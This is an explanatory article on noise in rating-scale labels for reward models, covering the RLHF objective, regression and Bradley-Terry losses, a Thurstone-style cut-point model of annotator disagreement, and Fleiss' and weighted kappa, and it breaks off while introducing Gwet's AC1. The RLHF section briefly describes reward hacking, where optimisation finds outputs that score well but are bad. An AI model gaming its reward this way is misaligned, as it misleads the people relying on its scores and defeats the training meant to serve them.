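# Noise in rating-scale labels for reward models, and how borderline cases affect annotator agreement

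## Reward models and the rating scales they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs, and its scores guide the training of another model. Developers use reward models when they cannot write down a rule for deciding whether an output is good, for example whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or a generated video looks natural. To collect the judgements, they often ask people to rate outputs on a short scale, such as 1 to 5. People disagree about these ratings, sometimes badly, and the reward model learns from the disagreement too. Some of the disagreement may come from the scale itself, since two people who see almost the same quality can still choose different numbers.

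A chatbot's reward model takes a prompt and one response as input and outputs a single number. Engineers usually build it by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reward models for images and video are built in much the same way, starting from a model that can process pictures as well as words.

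### How the score trains another model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which means generating several outputs for one prompt, scoring them all and keeping the best. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used their video reward model this way in *VideoScore2*. Developers can also train the generating model on the selected outputs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the score inside the training loop. The model in training, known as the policy, produces an output $y$ for a prompt $x$, the reward model returns a score $r(x,y)$, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The objective is

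$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model as it stood before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from that starting point. A larger $\beta$ allows less drift. The penalty is there because the reward model only stands in for human judgement, and enough optimisation against it tends to turn up outputs that score well and are bad. The usual name for this is reward hacking.

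Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation (Jin, Cai and colleagues, *Z-Reward*, 2026). Because of that division, a group whose scores span a tenth of a point can change the policy about as much as a group whose scores span two points. Small errors in the score can therefore do harm. Reward models also guide training outside research. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes production chat models whose reinforcement learning is guided by a reward model, built on Llama 3.1 70B, that scores individual responses.

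### Pointwise and pairwise labels

A pointwise label is a score or category that a rater gives to one output on its own. A pairwise label is a rater's judgement of which of two outputs is better or, in some cases, that they are tied.

In an invented example, a generator returns two clips for the prompt "a dog catches a red frisbee on a beach". Clip A is a little blurry, but the dog jumps and closes its jaws on the frisbee as a real dog would. Clip B is sharp, but the frisbee passes through the dog's muzzle before it sticks. A rater scores each clip from 1 to 5 on the three qualities that He and colleagues used, then compares the clips on the same three.

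| | Visual quality | Text alignment | Physical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, pointwise | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Clip B, pointwise | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A against B, pairwise | B better | tie | A better |

Asked for a single overall verdict, the rater would probably pick A. A reader can roughly infer the bottom row from the two above it, but can't recover the scores of 4 and 2 from "A better" alone.

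Pairwise labels can register differences too small for a rating scale to capture. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated chatbot responses on a five-level scale and then compared the same responses in pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This figure probably overstates the advantage of pairwise labels. The annotators could not declare a tie, and three people choosing at random between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other would all agree a quarter of the time. The team also kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair, out of up to five, which further raises the chance of apparent consistency. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that annotators could distinguish between videos to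 which they had given identical scores.

Many papers also use "pointwise" in a second sense, for any reward model that scores one output at a time, whatever labels it learned from. The model in *CharacterFlywheel* is pointwise in this sense, even though it learned from pairwise comparisons.

### The regression loss and the Bradley-Terry loss

A training loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what the label calls for, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. For pointwise labels the standard choice is a regression loss, which penalises the squared gap between the model's score and the label $s$:

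$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

If the reward model gives clip A a 3.4 for physical consistency and the label is 4, the squared-error loss is 0.36. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of the loss, the average mismatch between score and rating over a dataset, where the mismatch can be measured with functions such as squared error or cross-entropy.

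This loss requires a numerical label for each output, and a 4 must mean the same thing across raters and prompts. It also treats the levels as evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5. When raters disagree, the score with the smallest total loss is the mean of their labels, so labels of 3, 4 and 4 pull the model towards 3.67. The loss is the same whether the rater who chose 3 was certain or nearly chose 4.

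For pairwise labels most teams use the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one output depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the output that the rater preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the model scores clip A at 3.4 and clip B at 2.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.71. The loss is then 0.34 if the rater preferred A and 1.24 if the rater preferred B.

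This loss requires only the winner of each pair, so raters do not have to agree on what a 4 means. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions under which the formula holds. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives each response's utility with some bias and picks whichever response looks better, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. The formula therefore already allows for some pairs being labelled the wrong way round, most often when the utilities are close.

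Training with the Bradley-Terry loss produces scores without a fixed zero. Adding 10 to the scores of both clips leaves the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.34 but raises the regression loss on clip A from 0.36 to 88.36. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference, so a score of 2 may not mean the same quality on two different prompts. Sun and colleagues note that the two outputs in a pair can come from different prompts. Comparisons across prompts would remove most of this freedom to shift scores, but annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt.

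The best Bradley-Terry model of Wang and colleagues produced scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on one benchmark, while their regression models typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of the training labels. Jin and colleagues also criticize the Bradley-Terry loss because it keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, so training can keep pushing two scores apart long after their order is right.

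Studies disagree about which loss gives the more accurate model. Wang and colleagues tested both on the same prompts and responses, measuring how often each model ranked the better answer first on RewardBench, a standard test set. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0, while the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5, or 92.7 when they weighted each pair by how strongly the annotators preferred the winner. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* also collected both kinds of label from the same annotators, but found that the Bradley-Terry model stayed ahead of regression as the dataset grew. Wang and colleagues scored higher than with either loss alone, at 93.7, by training with regression first and Bradley-Terry second, so the two kinds of label seem to carry partly different information.

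### Likert-type scales

Pointwise labels for reward models usually come from a Likert-type scale, on which a rater chooses one of a short ordered set of levels, such as 1 to 5. The scale is named after Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist who devised the method for questionnaires. A Likert scale proper combines the answers to a whole set of such questions, often eight or more, so a single question is called "Likert-type". The levels normally have descriptions. In Lambert's example for chatbot answers, a 5 means correct, clear and unusually helpful, a 3 means adequate, and a 1 means wrong or useless. Teams sometimes use the same format to compare two answers, with levels from "A much better" to "B much better", but those labels are pairwise.

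Even if comparisons pick up finer differences, teams still collect ratings, mainly because they want a score that means something by itself. A developer cleaning a training set may want to discard everything below a 3. A model that learned only from comparisons can rank ten answers to a prompt, but it can't show whether the best one is good enough to keep. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data for this reason. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) also lists thresholding and filtering as uses for models with a Bradley-Terry loss, as long as they score one image at a time. But that loss doesn't set a fixed zero for the scores, so a cut-off that works for one prompt may be too strict or too lax for another.

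Ratings also make it easy to record several attributes of one item. In an example from *VideoScore* (2024), a video gets 4 for visual quality and 4 for temporal consistency, but 2 for factual consistency and 1 for matching its prompt. An overall judgment would hide that the video looks good but doesn't show what the prompt asked for. Raters can also compare items attribute by attribute, as in the frisbee table, but comparing every pair of ten videos for one prompt takes 45 comparisons per attribute, while rating them takes ten ratings. In principle, ratings also put outputs for different prompts on one scale, so a team can see which kinds of prompt its generator handles worst.

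Such scales are still used. For VideoFeedback2, the dataset behind *VideoScore2*, 15 trained annotators rated 27,168 videos on three qualities, using whole numbers from 1 to 5, for a total of 81,504 scores. *EditReward* (2025) uses a four-level scale for two attributes in a dataset of about 200,000 image edits. In 2026, Jin and colleagues built a five-level rubric for four attributes of generated images. They attached 15 to 20 example images to each level of each attribute and let annotators give half points.

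That rubric was written with care because raters are known to disagree often about which level to assign. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, a paper on reward models for video, attribute low agreement on such scales to borderline items, whose quality lies near the boundary between two levels. If they are right, much of the disagreement comes from forcing a continuous judgement into a few levels, and a better label format might remove it. Otherwise, the raters disagree about the quality of the videos themselves or about what the levels mean, and changing the number of levels would leave most of the disagreement in place.

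## How a continuous judgement becomes a discrete label

Psychologists have modelled how people turn a continuous impression into a level on a scale for about a century. Their model is simple enough that you can calculate by hand how often two raters should disagree about an item, and the calculation gives an upper limit on how much disagreement borderline items can explain.

### The cut-point model

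Suppose each item has an underlying quality $q$, a point on a continuous line. A rater never perceives $q$ exactly. The rater perceives

$$x = q + s\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number $s$ is the size of the judgement noise. The larger it is, the more the perceived quality of the same item varies from one look to the next. The rater also has cut points $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$, the qualities at which they switch from one level to the next, and reports the level between whose cut points $x$ falls. The probability of reporting level $k$ is therefore

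$$P(k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_k-q}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_{k-1}-q}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. The lowest level has no lower limit and the highest has no upper one.

If the cut points on a five-level scale lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the level "3" covers everything from 2.5 to 3.5. A rater who perceives a clip's quality as 3.45 reports a 3, and one who perceives 3.55 reports a 4. A third rater, who perceives 2.55, also reports a 3. The labels don't record that the first rater's impression is nine times as far from the third's as from the second's.

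The noise term goes back to Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone noticed that people who compare the same two handwriting samples on different occasions don't always prefer the same one, and concluded that the perceived excellence of a sample must fluctuate. The standard deviation of that fluctuation, which he called the discriminal dispersion, is the $s$ of the cut-point model. Thurstone defined the quality scale so that a single observer's fluctuations follow a bell curve. He had to assume that the curve also holds for a group of people, which he thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of the specimen.

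Thurstone's paper deals with comparisons. The formula for graded answers appears in Samejima (1969), *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, a monograph on scoring tests. In her graded response model, the probability of a given score is the probability of reaching at least that score minus the probability of reaching at least the next one, as in the formula above. The continuous quantity in her model is a test-taker's ability, whereas here it is the quality of the item. But she also mentions attitudes, which can vary continuously even though people usually express them in discrete steps.

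Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, had two undergraduates sort eight sounds into eight levels of loudness and found no significant departure from a Thurstone model of this kind. This is mild support for the model, because the study had only two participants and loudness is much simpler to judge than whether a video looks natural.

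Making every level one unit wide is a convenience. Samejima points out that the unit of such a scale is arbitrary, so the model alone can't establish that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating the boundaries from the data instead, and warns that treating levels as evenly spaced can reverse the order of estimated effects, an error that more data won't fix. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on four ordered levels without assuming equal steps.

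### Two raters and one cut point

Take one cut point $c$ and two raters who share it. Each perceives a quality above the cut point with probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-c}{s}\right)$$

and below it with probability $1-p$. If their noise is independent, the chance that the first rater lands above and the second below is $p(1-p)$. The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that they fall on different sides is

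$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

This chance peaks at one half when the item lies exactly on the cut point ($p=0.5$). It falls to 27% when the item is one $s$ away and to 4% when it is two $s$ away. The border zone therefore extends about two $s$ on each side of a cut point, however wide the levels are.

On a full scale, an item's rating can also fall beyond the cut point on its other side. The chance that two raters agree is then the sum of the squared probabilities of all the levels. The table gives that chance for four items, from one in the middle of level 3 to one on the border with level 4.

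| Judgement noise | $q=3.0$ | $q=3.25$ | $q=3.4$ | $q=3.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0.1$ | 100% | 99% | 73% | 50% |
| $s=0.2$ | 98% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| $s=0.4$ | 64% | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| $s=0.8$ | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With $s=0.2$, raters almost always agree on the central item, at 3.0, but only about half the time on the borderline item, at 3.5, so the borderline item is easy to spot. Doubling the noise to $s=0.4$ hardly changes agreement on the borderline item but cuts agreement on the central one to 64%, because the central item is now only $1.25s$ from the cut point on either side. With $s=0.8$, the difference in agreement between the two items disappears.

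Annotators disagree noticeably more on borderline items only when the noise is small relative to the width of a level. When the noise is large, they are likely to disagree on any item, so it makes little sense to attribute disagreement to the items near the cut points.

The table is also based on the assumption that all items are equally hard to judge, but Thurstone expected an ambiguous item to have a larger dispersion than a clear one. Suppose a confusing clip sits at 3.0, in the middle of its level, but has $s=0.6$. Two raters agree about it 43% of the time, less often than they agree about a clear clip right on the border, so a split between raters is not enough to identify an item as borderline.

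### Average disagreement and the width of a level

Across a whole dataset, the amount of disagreement depends on how many items lie near a cut point. Two raters looking at the same item perceive qualities that differ, on average, by

$$E|x_1-x_2|=\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 1.13\,s$$

which is the mean absolute difference between two draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Now lay a row of cut points over the quality line, a distance $w$ apart. If the items are evenly spread, two impressions that lie a distance $d$ apart have a cut point between them with probability $d/w$, as long as $d$ is smaller than $w$. The average disagreement is then

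$$\bar D \approx 1.13\,\frac{s}{w}$$

Integrating $2p(1-p)$ across a single cut point gives the same result. With levels one unit wide, about 23% of rater pairs disagree when $s=0.2$. The rule overestimates disagreement when noise is large, because it counts two impressions more than a level apart as more than one disagreement. For $s=0.4$ it gives 45%, compared with an exact figure of 43%, and for $s=0.8$ it gives 90%, compared with 67%.

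This makes the borderline explanation less convincing when agreement is very low. If items are evenly spread and raters share their cut points, disagreement above 40% requires noise of nearly 0.4 of a level, and with that much noise the borderline items barely stand out from the rest. If raters agree about nearly everything except items close to a cut point, borderline cases can account for a disagreement rate of perhaps 25%.

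Items could cluster around a cut point. If every item lay between 3.25 and 3.75, $s=0.2$ would produce disagreement of about 38% instead of 23%. A generator might produce such a dataset if most of its clips were decent but had flaws that put them between "adequate" and "good".

The rule also predicts that halving the width of the levels doubles disagreement when the noise is small, and nearly doubles it otherwise. With half points, as on the rubric of Jin and colleagues, disagreement would rise from 23% to 43% if judgement noise stayed at 0.2 and annotators used every half point.

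Finer labels are no worse despite the extra disagreements, because the disagreements are smaller. Halving $w$ doubles the expected number of cut points between two raters' impressions, but each cut point now separates labels only half a point apart, so the average gap between their scores stays at $1.13\,s$. Fleiss' kappa counts only exact matches, so it reflects the extra disagreements but not their smaller size. Merging levels into a good-or-bad label leaves one cut point, so fewer items lie near a boundary and agreement rises, even though the raters perceive nothing more clearly and the label carries less information.

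### Raters with different cut points

So far both raters have shared the same cut points, but real raters may not. A strict rater might give a 4 only when perceived quality reaches 3.8, while a lenient one gives it at 3.2. If both perceive a clip's quality as 3.5, they could each be consistent and still disagree every time.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. Liberal and conservative raters may judge the tone of a political text by different standards, which each group applies consistently. Fatigue and inattention instead make a rater's label differ from that rater's own judgement. A clearer rubric might bring the standards closer together, but it won't do much to reduce errors caused by fatigue.

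In the simplest version, rater $j$ has a severity $a_j$ that moves all of that rater's cut points up or down together. If severities vary between raters with standard deviation $t$, the chance that a randomly chosen rater places an item above a given boundary is

$$P(\text{above})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-c}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\right)$$

When every label comes from a different rater, the pattern of labels depends on $s$ and $t$ only through the sum $s^2+t^2$. Raters with judgement noise $s=0.2$ and identical cut points produce the same pattern as raters with $s=0.12$ whose cut points vary by $t=0.16$, and as raters with no judgement noise and $t=0.2$, because the sum is 0.04 in all three cases. No statistical method can tell these cases apart without a further assumption.

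Letting each cut point move separately is harder to model. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions under noise, assumes that cut points are fixed, and an extension called the law of categorical judgment lets them vary. In *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)*, Rosner and Kochanski (2009) showed that the extension's long-accepted equation could produce negative probabilities, and derived a correct one. Theustomary calculation subtracts the probability of falling below a label's lower cut point from the probability of falling below its upper one, which can give a negative result when cut points vary independently and swap places. Shifting all the cut points together avoids this problem because their order stays the same.

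Having raters score the same item twice can separate judgement noise from severity, because each rater's cut points stay the same and any change in score comes from noise. In the example with $s=0.12$ and $t=0.16$, raters would disagree with themselves about 14% of the time and with one another about 23% of the time. If noise caused all the disagreement between raters, they would also disagree with themselves about 23% of the time.

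*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same rating both times in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. From these results, the $1.13\,s/w$ rule gives a judgement noise of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 of a level.

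With noise that small, two annotators with the same cut points should land two or more levels apart in fewer than 1% of comparisons. Yet ratings by different annotators were more than one point apart in 15.9% of comparisons for form, 18.5% for meaning and 21.9% for overall similarity. Twenty-four repeats is a small sample, and some annotators may have remembered their first answer, but the noise would have to be far larger than the repeats suggest to produce these gaps. If severity alone explained the gaps, severity would have to vary about three times as much as the noise. It seems at least as likely that the annotators had different ideas of what makes two responses similar.

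Rankings offer another way to separate the two, because a rater's severity applies to both items and cancels out. If both items have noise $s$, the chance of preferring the better one is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A-q_B}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

which is the simplest case of Thurstone's law. For two clips 0.2 apart, raters with $s=0.2$ pick the worse one 24% of the time. Raters with $s=0.12$ and scattered cut points pick it only 12% of the time, although the two groups' single ratings look the same. A passing mood can cancel as well. As Thurstone observed, someone who feels generous may see more merit in both specimens, so the comparison suffers less than either rating. He also described an effect in the other direction, where one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

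The same formula helps explain why annotators in Wang and colleagues' study often preferred one of two equally rated responses. Items at 2.7 and 3.3 both belong in level 3. A rater with $s=0.2$ gives both a 3 about 71% of the time, but prefers the better one in 98% of direct comparisons.

Analysts can also estimate severity without repeats or rankings, provided that each rater scores many items and the raters' sets of items overlap. A strict rater's scores will then be low across the board. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for ratings of summaries with a many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the graded response model named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. The model describes the odds of choosing one level over the level just below it:

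$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$, and $\tau_c$ the threshold between levels $c$ and $c+1$. The single number $\rho_r$ captures a rater's general strictness but not a lasting dislike of one particular summary, which looks like noise unless the rater scores that summary again.

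Raters can agree on the order of items even when they draw the lines between labels in very different places. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted such models to ratings of social media comments on a ten-question hate speech survey, separately for human raters and for nine language models. The language models had much higher thresholds on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, but the two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916 (1 would mean an identical order).

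### Where the model breaks down

The cut-point model assumes that quality is a single dimension and that raters divide it at stable points. Both assumptions can fail, and some failures resemble borderline noise in the final labels.

An overall score often combines several qualities. In the invented frisbee example, clip B is sharp but physically absurd. A rater who cares mostly about sharpness might give it a 4, and one who cares mostly about physics might give it a 2. Neither rater's judgement is near a cut point, and both would probably give the same score again the next day. Samejima ran into a similar problem when she fitted her model to the test answers of 883 junior high school students near Tokyo. The model fit two of the three puzzles she presents fairly well but fit the third badly, perhaps because solving it took a more mixed set of reasoning steps.

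An average near the middle of the scale can hide the same problem. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) examines words with average ratings near 3 on a 1-to-5 scale between abstract and concrete. In one cluster of nouns, 26% of the ratings were 1, 26% were 5, and only 19% were 3. Modest noise around a quality of 3 would not produce this split. Very large noise could, since the cut-point model with $s=2.5$ puts 27% of ratings at each end and 16% in the middle. But noise two and a half levels wide means that raters share almost no perception of the item, so calling it borderline would not explain their disagreement. More likely, they had different aspects of the word in mind. Repeated ratings from the same people could settle the question, since raters with a stable view would keep choosing the same end of the scale.

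Standards can also drift. A rater who has just watched ten terrible clips may give a mediocre one a 4. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. We would expect this pattern if both annotators had moved towards a common standard.

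Selection may account for part of that result. The 250 texts included some on which the first scores had differed by more than 50 points, so the first round probably contained unusually large errors that did not recur in the second. Either way, drift complicates the repeated-ratings test, because a shift in a rater's cut points between the two sessions looks like judgement noise.

Some raters avoid the extreme levels, which the model represents by placing their outermost cut points so far out that hardly any item passes them. If all raters do this on a five-level scale, only the cut points at 2.5 and 3.5 still affect the labels. For items spread evenly from 1 to 5 and $s=0.2$, disagreement drops from 23% to 11%, only because the raters have stopped using two levels. If only half the raters do it, an excellent clip at 5.0 gets a 5 from one half and a 4 from the other, so two randomly chosen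 raters disagree about half the time, even though the clip is far from the usual cut point at 4.5.

Scores can bunch up even when no one avoids the extremes, for instance because most of the items are good. *KathaTrace* (2026), a study of generated visual stories, does not use its ratings from 1 to 5 as evidence that its labels are reliable, because the ratings were high and covered too narrow a range.

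Raters may also fail to use the levels as an ordered series. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the language models' thresholds for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means at least one level is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. Human raters had trouble with the genocide question too, and the survey's creators had already merged its five answers into two. Yet the language models agreed closely on most questions, including the one about violence, so raters can agree well even when a scale's levels don't work as its designers intended.

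## What Fleiss' kappa measures on an ordered scale

Papers on rating datasets seldom print every label and usually summarize the disagreement in one statistic. When more than two people rate each item, that statistic is often Fleiss' kappa, as in the trials behind VideoScore. Joseph Fleiss introduced it in 1971 for categories with no order, such as psychiatric diagnoses. On a 1-to-5 scale, a low kappa can come from borderline cases, but also from an uneven distribution of labels or from having five levels instead of two.

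### Working it out by hand

The formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P$ is raw agreement, the share of rater pairs that give an item the same label, averaged over all items. $P_e$ is chance agreement, the raw agreement you would expect if raters assigned labels at random in the observed proportions. Kappa's numerator, $P - P_e$, is the agreement beyond chance, and its denominator, $1 - P_e$, is the largest value the numerator could take. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

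If $n$ raters label each of $N$ items, and $n_{ik}$ of them give item $i$ the level $k$, then

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k\frac{n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n(n-1)},\qquad P_e=\sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is level $k$'s share of all the labels. In an invented example, four raters score five clips. Four raters make six pairs.

| | Ratings | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
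| Clip 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Clip 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Clip 4 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Clip 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The average agreement is $P=0.567$. The 20 labels consist of three 1s, four 2s, three 3s, five 4s and five 5s, so $P_e=0.15^2+0.20^2+0.15^2+0.25^2+0.25^2=0.21$. Kappa is $(0.567-0.21)/(1-0.21)=0.45$.

Fleiss' formula pools the labels of all raters before it estimates chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for two raters, uses each rater's own proportions. Gwet (2008) sets out both formulas in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. The difference matters when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose two raters rank a set of clips identically, but the lenient one calls 70% of them good and the strict one only 30%. They agree on 60% of the clips. The pooled labels are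 half good and half bad, so chance agreement is 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.20. Cohen's chance agreement is $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, which gives a kappa of 0.31. Both values are low even though the raters rank the clips identically.

### Near misses and distant disagreements

In the table of five clips, raters who disagree are always one level apart. If the dissenting votes on the last three clips are rearranged so that clip 3 gets 2, 2, 2, 5, clip 4 gets 4, 4, 4, 2 and clip 5 gets 1, 1, 1, 3, the disagreements on these clips grow to two or three levels. Fleiss' kappa is still 0.45, because the number of matching pairs and the number of labels at each level haven't changed.

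Weighted kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. The documentation of MedCalc, a statistics program, lists the usual credits for a five-level scale. With linear weights, labels one step apart earn 0.75 of a full match, and labels two, three and four steps apart earn 0.5, 0.25 and nothing. Quadratic weights are more generous to small gaps, with credits of about 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and zero. With quadratic weights the formula reduces to

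$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{observed mean squared gap}}{\text{mean squared gap expected by chance}}$$

Applied to all pairs of the four raters, it gives 0.89 for the original ratings and 0.54 after the odd votes change places.

Suppose raters use all five levels of a scale equally, match exactly on 60% of pairs and differ by one step on the other 40%. Chance agreement is 0.2, so kappa is $(0.6-0.2)/0.8=0.5$. The observed mean squared difference is 0.4, compared with 4 for two labels drawn at random, so quadratically weighted kappa is 0.9. Raters who always agree on half the items and pick levels at random on the rest also match 60% of the time, but their kappa and weighted kappa are both 0.5. A weighted kappa much higher than kappa therefore indicates one-step disagreement.

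*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports unweighted, linearly weighted and quadratically weighted kappa for two social psychologists who judged how responsible characters in short stories were for a bad outcome, on a four-level scale from "no" to "high". For English stories adapted from Reddit posts, kappa was 0.75 unweighted, 0.84 with linear weights and 0.92 with quadratic weights. For stories about vicarious blame, where one character may have to answer for another's act, unweighted kappa was slightly higher, at 0.77, but the weighted values were lower, at 0.80 and 0.84. The two experts' disagreements about vicarious blame probably spanned more levels, although a different spread of labels could also narrow the gap between unweighted and weighted kappa.

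However, one-step disagreement isn't the same as borderline disagreement. The next table applies the cut-point model to items spread evenly from 1 to 5, rated by people who use the same cut points.

| Judgement noise | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0.2$ | 77% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| $s=0.4$ | 58% | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| $s=0.8$ | 38% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The gap between the two kappas is widest in the bottom row, where raters disagree about as often on items in the middle of a level as on items at its edge. Roughly three quarters of their disagreements are still by a single step, because noise of 0.8 of a level seldom puts two impressions more than two levels apart. So a wide gap rules out wild disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the disputed items lie near a cut point. The top row better shows the effect of borderline cases alone, because disagreement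 there is mostly confined to items near the cut points. When the items are evenly spread, kappa in that row is still about 0.7.

### Lopsided labels

Two raters sort clips into good and bad and agree on 80% of them. If they use the two labels equally often, chance agreement is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ and kappa is 0.6. If 90% of their labels are "good", chance agreement is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ and kappa is −0.11.

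Gwet gives an example in which two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people and the coefficient is −0.03, and credits Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein with describing the paradox in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). The paradox also occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) revisits a study in which two examiners gave a yes-or-no breeding verdict on 60 eyes. They agreed on 53, with 52 "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. The paper also recalculates kappa with the 53 agreements split 27 and 26 and the number of disagreements unchanged, and gets 0.77.

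If raters are equally accurate on both categories, their raw agreement doesn't depend on how common each category is. Kappa still falls as one category becomes rare, which Gwet attributes to a rise in chance agreement.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the labels are for. In the 90/10 example, the raters disagree on 20 clips in every 100 and never agree that a clip is bad. The raters in Gwet's example never agree on the rarer category either. For a team that wants to filter out bad clips, a kappa near zero is a fair warning. Raw agreement is the better measure for a team that wants to know how many labels would change if someone else had done the rating.

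A legal dataset shows how much lopsided labels can lower kappa, and how easy it is to overstate their effect. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models label answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. One label, faithfulness, recorded how well the retrieved legal text supported the answer, in four categories from "fully supported" to "contradicted". The models agreed on 84.3% of pairs, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.379. Franzone and colleagues point out that 86% of the answers were labelled fully supported, which raised chance agreement to 74.7%.

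But chance agreement was also 74.7% for the label that recorded whether an answer was correct, and there kappa was 0.771. The two labels were equally lopsided by this measure, so the difference in kappa comes from raw agreement. It was 94.2% for correctness, which means the models disagreed about faithfulness nearly three times as often as about correctness. High chance agreement magnified the difference, since with $P_e$ at 74.7% every extra percentage point of disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.04.

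The low agreement on faithfulness carried over into the training data. Franzone and colleagues turned the labels into preference pairs, preferring the answer with the better label on the first criterion where the two answers differed. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other models' labels, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. However, 957 of the 1,220 pairs depended only on whether an answer attempted the question or declined it. The models almost never disagreed on this, and 99.8% of these pairs kept their direction. The reported figures imply that only about 62% of the remaining 263 pairs did. Since so few pairs reversed, most of those that did not keep their direction must have ended up with no clear winner.

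Gwet's remedy for the paradox is a statistic called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

$$P_e=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

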